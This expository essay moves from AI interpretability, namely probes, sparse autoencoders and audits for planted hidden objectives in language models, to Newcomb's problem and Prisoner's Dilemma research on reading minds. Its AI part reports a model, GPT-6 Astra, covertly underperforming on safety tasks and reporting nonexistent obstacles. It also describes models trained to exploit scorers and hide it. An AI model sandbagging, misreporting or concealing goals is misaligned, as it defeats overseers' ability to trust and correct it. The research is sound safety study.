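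In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, then tested it on situations such as concealing insider trading. When set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. That is far better than people do with human liars, but if one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, fewer than one alarm in ten will be genuine. A probe is therefore most useful as a first check. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI uses probes this way, and other models then review the reasoning and actions.

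A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model rates film reviews and has just two activations, *h₁* for how favourable a review is and *h₂* for whether it is in French. It calculates its rating as

rating = 3*h₁* + 0*h₂*

A probe that reads *h₂* will identify French reviews perfectly, but the model's rating would be the same whatever the value of *h₂*. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model takes the language into account.

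A powerful probe can also compute something that the model never computes. If a model stores the numbers 3 and 5, a probe with enough layers can learn to output 8, even though the model never adds them. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019. They trained the same kind of probe to predict labels that they had assigned to words at random. A probe that learns those labels almost as well as the real ones is relying largely on its own ability to learn.

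Finding out whether a model uses the information a probe detects requires an experiment on the model itself. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had found and measured how the model's predictions changed. A probe's accuracy in detecting a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on that property. Neuroscientists can rarely intervene so precisely in a person's brain. The experiment can still mislead, because a model may store the same information in two places and make the same predictions after losing one copy.

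Training a probe requires labelled examples, so researchers must know in advance what to look for. A deception probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanied deception in the examples, such as an instruction to play a part. Researchers would not notice this until the model deceived someone without such an instruction.

### Splitting activations into features

Feature splitting starts without any labels. Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have activations at any one layer, so a single activation may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each list of activations, *x*, as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large dictionary:

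x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a direction that the autoencoder learns, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for nearly all of them. Training minimises

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The second term keeps the number of active features small. Raising λ leaves fewer features to read at a time but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers then collect the passages in which a feature is most active and usually ask another language model to describe what those passages have in common.

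In 2024, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model claimed to be the bridge. This is better evidence than a probe gives that the model uses the feature, because changing the feature changed what the model did.

The reconstruction is incomplete, however. The unexplained share is the squared error divided by the total variation in the activations. Suppose an activation list is (3, 4), measured from the average, and the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0). The best reconstruction is (3, 0), which leaves 16 of 25 units unexplained, or 64%. Adding the direction (0, 1) would reduce the error to zero. In Anthropic's experiment, the autoencoders had up to 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active at once on average, and left up to 35% of the variation unexplained.

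The leftover part affects what the model can do. In the same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with a reconstruction built from 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an observer can read therefore omit information that GPT-4 uses to predict text, and anything a model uses to hide a goal might be in the missing part.

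A feature's label can also be wrong or too broad. A feature active in recipes with chocolate shows that the model is processing something related to chocolate, but it could be active because the user asked for a cake or because the model adds chocolate to every recipe.

### Planting a goal and looking for it

To test whether these methods reveal a model's goal, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and not to admit doing so. For example, the model learned from invented documents that the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

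Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three could examine its internals and its training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. With only four teams, this is more a demonstration than a measurement. Searching the training data, which included documents describing the flaws, may also have helped the successful teams as much as looking inside the model.

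A larger experiment separates the two. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It got no training data, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. These are some of the results:

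| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also see how it continued many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Also see what it wrote when asked to produce the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Also see how it continued answers that someone else had begun | 51.6% |
| Also push its activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

The three methods that raised the success rate work entirely from outside the model. They rely on a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts, and without it they did no better than chatting with the model being tested. Tools that read or changed activations did help with some models. In models that learned the planted behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models that learned it from example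 conversations, the tools made almost no difference. Feature splitting added little for any type of model.

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, sometimes it couldn't separate the useful results from the noise, and sometimes it saw the evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model, so a stronger one might get more from the same tools.

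Methods that look inside a model have done better in other tests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, such as what secret that model was keeping. On three tasks with planted secrets, the trained model beat every other method that used activations, and on two of them it matched or beat the best method that didn't look inside. In that very crude method, the researchers began a user's message with "The secret is..." and let the model with the secret finish it.

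### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because brief training on one subject can leave obvious traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines unintended oddities in models.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining code with a function called randomNum(max, min). Its explanation said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. This error appeared in 26 of 30 attempts. It appeared in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two parameters *a* and *b*, so the original names had evidently caused it.

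The researchers ran thousands of such experiments and used them to test explanations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, a capable language model, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some versions, Opus could also consult one of three tools that read the target's activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a network trained to describe activations in plain English.

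None of the tools made its predictions more accurate. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used. The tools affected Opus's predictions, but misled it about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour it caused, such as parameter names and a wrong range, but hardly ever connected the two. The plain-English descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

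Similarly, a complete recording of the games-console chip revealed many correlations but little about how the chip worked. Karvonen and colleagues, however, only let the tools read activations, because anyone free to intervene could make the edit, rerun the model and see the answer. With full access, then, an explanation is easy to check once someone has thought of it. The difficulty is choosing which of countless possible explanations to check, and an observer using inverse planning faces the same difficulty when she lists her hypotheses.

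After Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of such experiments, the models became better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training.

An experiment can also identify the cause of a behaviour but leave its purpose unclear. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra added needless preliminaries to safety research tasks, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi recounts that they gave it matched coding tasks under two descriptions. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious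 decision to do badly.

The description clearly made a difference, but the reason is unclear. Astra might have been undermining safety research, or, as OpenAI's Marcus Williams suggests, it might have found the tasks dubious and done them badly instead of refusing outright. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits either explanation. If Williams is right, Astra should also do badly on dubious tasks unrelated to safety research, and do well on safety tasks that are plainly harmless. OpenAI owns the model and can run as many of these tests as it likes, which nobody can do with a colleague who seems to be working slowly on purpose.

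### Traits hidden in plain numbers

Sometimes even the outputs contain information that only a particular kind of reader can use. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on what was left. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although no list had mentioned an animal.

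The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models, except with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had apparently started from the same weights. Language models that Cloud and colleagues asked to inspect the numbers also could not reliably detect the trait. It therefore seems unlikely that the lists encoded the trait in a way that any clever reader could decode.

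A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the original's by a small change, Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the original model's outputs change when its weights do. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the original weights and learns to imitate those outputs changes its own weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. Comparing this with the teacher's change gives

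Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so a small step of training never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. If the outputs differ at all from the original's, the step moves the student closer. A student with other starting weights has a different matrix in place of Jᵀ, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In the terms used for reaching hands, the lists encode the love of owls, but almost no observer can read it out. Searching the lists for suspicious words won't help, because they contain none. A researcher who has the original model could train a fresh copy on the lists and question it, but she would still have to think of asking about animals.

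## Perfect mind-readers and limited ones

Anyone with a copy of a language model can ask the copy a question today that the original will be asked tomorrow. If the model always writes its most probable token, the copy should give the same answer as the original. A researcher could then predict the original's answer almost perfectly without knowing why the model will give it.

Philosophers and game theorists who imagine perfect mind-readers seldom explain how such readers could avoid every error, because their arguments are about what would follow if such readers existed. The observers in experiments on gaze, movement, lies and brain recordings were all limited mind-readers. They inferred some mental states from partial signals and made mistakes.

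| | Perfect reader | Limited reader |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any thought or act the story needs | A few states, such as which of two words someone is thinking |
| Certainty | Never wrong | Wrong at some rate, which nobody may have measured |
| Evidence | Unspecified | Particular signals, plus a prior |
| Time | Knows as early as the story needs | Often knows only seconds before the act, or afterwards |
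| Concealment | No disguise works | Targets can hide or fake the signals |

Most thought experiments need a mind-reader who is perfect in only some of these respects. For example, a predictor who always knows which box someone will choose doesn't need to know anything about that person's childhood.

### Predicting an act and knowing a thought

A neighbour can predict that a man will catch his usual train without knowing whether he is looking forward to work. But someone who did know his thoughts might still predict his actions wrongly. Suppose a woman has until Friday to choose between two jobs. On Monday, a perfect reader of her thoughts would find that she prefers the first job's town and the second job's salary, and that she hasn't decided. If a phone call on Thursday will settle the matter, the reader can't tell on Monday which job she will take without also predicting the call.

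### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known puzzle about a nearly perfect reader. *Newcomb's Problem* describes a chooser who faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. An alien called Omega has already predicted her choice and left. It put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box.

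| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced the puzzle in print. As far as the chooser knew, the predictor had never been wrong about her, and it was "almost certainly" right this time. No track record could justify more confidence than that. If Omega had made 67 predictions and got them all right, it might still be wrong one time in 100, because a predictor with that error rate has about an even chance of such a record.

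Some people treat their own choice as evidence of what Omega predicted. Let *p* be Omega's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take both. The expected winnings are then

one box: 1,000,000*p*

both boxes: 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000

Taking one box is better when the first figure is larger, which means

*p* > 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005

Omega therefore needs to be right only slightly more than 50.05% of the time. At that accuracy, if half of people take one box and half take both, its prediction carries less than a millionth of a bit of information about the choice. If the predictor were right 54% of the time, as people are when judging whether someone is lying, one-boxers would receive an average of $540,000 and two-boxers $461,000.

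The threshold is so low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If it held either $2,000 or nothing, Omega would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading here. Suppose 90% of people take one box, and a lazy predictor expects everyone to do so. He is right 90% of the time, but he fills the opaque box for everybody, so nobody's choice is evidence of what is in it. More generally, let *a* be the probability that the predictor expected one box if she takes one, and *b* the probability that he expected one box if she takes both. Someone who treats her choice as evidence should take one box when

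*a* − *b* > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

For the lazy predictor, *a* and *b* are both 1, and she should take both boxes.

A causal reasoner takes both boxes no matter how accurate Omega is, because Omega has gone and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. If *x* is the probability that it holds the million, she can expect 1,000,000*x* from the opaque box alone and 1,000,000*x* + 1,000 from both. Omega's accuracy doesn't appear in either figure. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise her to take both, whether or not the million was there.

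People who take one box reply that they end up richer. If Omega predicts correctly 90% of the time, they win $900,000 on average, while people who take both boxes win $101,000. The causal reasoner answers that Omega had already put the million in the box for most of the people who took only one, and that each of them would have left with another $1,000 by taking both.

Her usual argument relies on the principle that one should choose an option that does better in every state of affairs one can't influence. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, offer counterexamples to this principle but still defend taking both boxes, by linking rational choice to getting the most actual value. So even if everyone agreed on how well Omega reads minds, they would still disagree about what is rational.

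### Whether a perfect reader could exist

Omega keeps its prediction hidden. If both boxes were transparent, their contents would reveal the prediction, and a contrary chooser could always prove Omega wrong. She would take both boxes if she saw the million, and only the empty box if she didn't. Omega could know how she would respond to each arrangement, but it could not show her a prediction that would come true. It could still predict her choice correctly if she didn't see the prediction before acting.

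Some announced predictions come true even though they affect the outcome. Suppose that if a pollster announces a turnout of *x*%, the actual turnout will be (80 − *x*/2)%. An announcement of 53⅓% would then be correct. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecaster can find such a figure when people's response varies continuously with the forecast. The contrary chooser's response doesn't vary this way, because she can only take one box or both.

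Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that keeping a prediction secret doesn't always help the predictor. If a contrary man has the same information and can calculate as well as she can, he can work out her prediction and do the opposite.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that both people could finish their calculations. Suppose the predictor needs ten more steps than the man uses, because she has to work through everything he will do. He likewise needs ten more steps than she uses, because he has to reproduce her prediction. If she takes *P* steps and he takes *A*, then

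*P* ≥ *A* + 10 and *A* ≥ *P* + 10

No numbers satisfy both conditions, so at least one of the two, the predictor or the contrary man, will run out of time. Scriven's argument therefore allows for a predictor who can always predict people who calculate less than she does. But no predictor with a fixed limit can count on predicting a contrary man who has enough time to repeat her whole calculation.

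*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves limits on inference that hold whatever the laws of physics are. Wolpert, a physicist, treats observing, predicting and remembering as the same kind of task, performed by an "inference device". Someone sets up the device to answer a question, and it ends in a state that means yes or no. No device can answer every possible question correctly, because one possible question is whether its own answer will be no.

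Two devices can't both be perfect readers of each other either, if people can set them up independently. Suppose Ann sets her machine to light its lamp if Bob's lamp will be on, and Bob sets his to light its lamp if Ann's will be off. If Ann's lamp is on and her machine is right, Bob's lamp is on. If his machine is right too, Ann's lamp must be off. Starting with Ann's lamp off leads to a similar contradiction, so one of the machines must be wrong.

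Wolpert extended this work in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), which includes theorems about "Laplace's demon", an imaginary intellect that could calculate the whole future from a complete description of the present. The limits apply even in a universe with finitely many states, and even to devices more powerful than any ordinary computer. They don't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics.

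Ann's machine could still always be right about Bob's lamp if Bob's machine couldn't do the same for hers. The theorems don't limit how accurately a device could predict whether a stranger will take one box or two. Omega doesn't need to be the kind of mind-reader they rule out, one who can answer every question, including questions about her own answers.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert at night. He promises another driver a reward if she takes him home. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does anything that will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying the reward would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The driver can tell, so she leaves him in the desert.

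The man would be better off as someone who keeps such promises, even if the driver were a poor judge of character. Let *V* be the value of the rescue to him and *c* the cost of the reward. Let *a* be the probability that she rescues a man who would pay, and *b* the probability that she rescues one who wouldn't. Being a payer is better when

*a*(*V* − *c*) > *bV*

If the rescue is worth $100,000 to him, the reward is $1,000, and she judges both kinds of man equally well, she needs to be right only about 50.25% of the time.

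Before the driver looks at him, the hitchhiker can help cause the outcome he wants by becoming someone who will pay, so a causal reasoner has a reason to do this if he can. Taking one box after Omega has gone has no such effect. The disagreement is about whether it is rational for the hitchhiker to pay once he is home. Parfit thought it could be rational to become someone who then acts irrationally. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

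Knowing the man's present thoughts might not be enough, because the driver also has to predict what he will do. The man could sincerely intend to pay, show no sign of deceit, and then change his mind at his front door.

### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier used the idea of a visible character in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to defend cooperation between self-interested people. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009) summarises Gauthier's conclusion that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme even when another action would bring more utility.

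Gauthier's problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two people can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A straightforward maximiser always defects. A conditional cooperator, whom Gauthier calls a constrained maximiser, cooperates with people he recognises as conditional cooperators.

How well this works depends on how visible people's dispositions are. Others can see a transparent person's dispositions perfectly and an opaque person's not at all. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

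He sets the payoff for defecting against a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. The other symbols are:

- *u″*, the payoff to each when both cooperate
- *u′*, the payoff to each when neither does, with 1 > *u″* > *u′* > 0
- *r*, the proportion of conditional cooperators in the population
- *p*, the probability that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate
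- *q*, the probability that a conditional cooperator fails to recognise a straightforward maximiser, who exploits him

Everyone can start from *u′*, the payoff without cooperation. A conditional cooperator gains *u″* − *u′* when he and another recognise each other, and loses *u′* when someone exploits him. His expected payoff is

*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − *u′* whenever he meets a conditional cooperator who fails to recognise him, so he can expect

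*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

The conditional cooperator does better when

*rp*(*u″* − *u′*) > *rq*(1 − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*qu′*

Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*))

If *u′* is 1/3, *u″* is 2/3 and half the population are conditional cooperators, the two terms on the right are 2 and 1. Conditional cooperators must then succeed with each other more than three times as often, per meeting, as maximisers exploit them.

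With the same payoffs, the required ratio is 1 + 1/*r*. It is about 2.1 if 90% of people are conditional cooperators, but 11 if only 10% are. Cooperators in a small minority therefore need to be very good at reading others, because most people they meet would exploit them.

If everyone is transparent, *q* is zero and conditional cooperators do better as long as they sometimes meet each other. If everyone is opaque, a conditional cooperator who trusts strangers trusts both kinds equally often. The ratio is then at most 1, which is always too low because *u″* is less than 1, making the first term on the right greater than 1. Reading others slightly better than chance isn't enough either, because a conditional cooperator risks a large loss for a moderate gain, whereas Parfit's hitchhiker gives up a small reward to be rescued.

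### When a change of mind shows

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass gave translucency a different meaning in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013). Game theorists usually assume that if one player switches strategy, the others keep theirs. A translucent player thinks the others might notice his switch and change their own strategies. For example, Capraro and Halpern suggest in *Translucent Players* (2014) that someone who decides to defect might expect his partner to sense his guilt.

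Suppose cooperating costs a player *c* and gives his partner *b*. He believes that his partner will cooperate with probability β. He also believes that if he switched to defecting, a partner who was going to cooperate would notice with probability α and defect too. He can expect β*b* − *c* from cooperating and β(1 − α)*b* from defecting, so he should cooperate when

αβ*b* > *c*

If cooperating costs $1, αβ must be more than a half when the partner gets $2, but only more than a tenth when the partner gets $10. This could help explain why people cooperate more when it benefits their partner more. Capraro and Halpern show that the same approach reproduces many regularities in how people behave in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other well-known games.

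A causal reasoner can accept this argument, because the player thinks that his choice could affect his partner's. The same reasoner couldn't apply it to Omega, whose prediction is already fixed. The argument also depends on what the player believes about being noticed, even if he is wrong. In experiments that Thomas Gilovich and colleagues published in 1998, liars overestimated how many listeners would catch them. Such people might cooperate with partners who couldn't read them at all.

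### Can people tell who will cooperate?

In 1993, Robert Frank, Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether strangers could predict each other's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They put 99 people into groups of three, told them about the game and let them talk for 30 minutes. The players could make promises but had no way to enforce them. Each player then privately chose whether to cooperate or defect with each of the other two, and predicted their choices, which gave 198 predictions. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, in the same proportions as in Gauthier's example.

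Players cooperated 73.7% of the time. Predictions of cooperation were right 80.7% of the time and predictions of defection 56.8% of the time, which corresponds to these counts:

| | Cooperated | Defected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to cooperate | 130 | 31 | 161 |
| Expected to defect | 16 | 21 | 37 |
| Total | 146 | 52 | 198 |

The predictions contained some information, since the people predicted to defect did so far more often than the rest. But the predictions were right only 151 times, while someone who always predicted cooperation would have been right 146 times.

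These players probably didn't read each other well enough for Gauthier's argument to work. Suppose everyone who cooperated was a conditional cooperator and everyone who defected was a straightforward maximiser. Players correctly expected cooperation from 89% of the cooperators, so two cooperators would recognise each other about 79% of the time. They also expected cooperation from 60% of the defectors. That makes *p*/*q* about 1.3, while Gauthier's condition requires about 2.4 with this proportion of cooperators.

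In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar experiments and reanalysed one by Jeannette Brosig. They measured accuracy by dividing the odds that players predict cooperation from a cooperator by the odds that they predict it from a defector. Guessing gives an odds ratio of 1.

| Experiment | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 394 | 10 minutes in pairs | 2.58 |
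| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 168 | 25 minutes in threes or fours | 0.90 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 167 | 30 minutes in threes | 2.19 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes in twos or threes | 4.00 |

Combining these with the 1993 experiment and another replication gave an odds ratio of 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. If half the players cooperated and people predicted cooperation half the time, their predictions would be right about 60% of the time. The results varied a lot between experiments. Among the four in the table, the odds ratio was highest in the one where partners would learn each other's decisions, though the difference may have had another cause.

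People predict each other's choices less accurately when they talk without knowing a game is coming. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes before telling them about the game. The students then predicted 109 of 206 choices correctly, almost exactly the 108.1 expected by chance. Always predicting cooperation would have been right 136 times. Earlier research had linked leaning back, crossing the arms and touching the face or hands to selfish choices, but these behaviors didn't predict defection in this study.

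In 87% of cases, a student expected her partner to make the same choice she had just made. She may have assumed that others were like her, or she may have wanted to justify her choice. Players who know about the game beforehand can discuss it and make promises, which gives their partners something much more specific to judge than small talk.

Promises might also make people predictable without revealing a fixed character. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher point out that many people cooperate if they expect their partner to cooperate. Someone who can tell that her partner trusts her may therefore be able to predict his choice. But Fehr and Fischbacher found that although predictions were better than chance, selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators.

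Their paper's title refers to a thought experiment in which cooperators all have green beards and so can find each other. In a doctoral thesis, Pradel describes Frank's version, in which the beard is an emotion. People who can't help feeling guilt and sympathy show it, and others choose them as partners. But a selfish person who could fake these emotions would get the same partners and then exploit them. Frank replied that if natural selection can improve the fake signal, it can also improve the real one, so the two signals may stay in an arms race.

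Cheats may sometimes be better at hiding their intentions than others are at detecting them. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell first measured how often students cooperated with unknown partners, then let them choose partners from people they could see. In two sets of experiments, 23% and 21% of the most cooperative students were not chosen in a given round, compared with 7% and 8% of those who had never cooperated. Only 27 of the 234 students were in the most cooperative group, so these figures are rough. But if students had been guessing, cooperators shouldn't have been passed over more often than defectors.

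### Using an average as if it were certainty

An argument about a perfect reader can fail for a limited one, even one whose accuracy is far above the required 50.05%. Suppose Omega knows only which of two equally large towns each person comes from. In Ashby, 80% of people take one box, and in Barton, 80% take both. Omega fills the opaque box for everyone from Ashby and leaves it empty for everyone from Barton, so it is right 80% of the time.

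A woman from Barton who knows how Omega works should take both boxes, even if she treats her choice as evidence. Her opaque box is empty whatever she does, so taking it alone would cost her $1,000. A perfect Omega couldn't work this way, because it would also have to be right about the people in Barton who take one box. An Omega that is right 80% of the time on average can be wrong about some groups.

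The hitchhiker has a similar problem. Drivers might recognise honest people slightly more often than chance, but he may be honest and still seem shifty. Becoming more willing to pay won't get him a lift if every driver misreads him.

A limited reader's accuracy can also fall once people have a reason to fool her. Suppose conditional cooperators recognise each other 90% of the time and maximisers exploit them 20% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 4.5, above the 3 that Gauthier's condition requires when half the population are conditional cooperators. If maximisers learn to look trustworthy and exploit cooperators 45% of the time, the ratio falls to 2, and people do better as maximisers. Someone arguing about transparent people can ignore this problem, because nobody can fool a perfect reader.

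A limited reader who treats her predictions as knowledge may also wrong the people she judges. A perfect reader could refuse to deal with everyone she expected to cheat without ever turning away an honest partner. If the players in the 1993 experiment had refused to play with everyone they expected to defect, 16 of their 37 refusals would have turned away someone who in fact cooperated.
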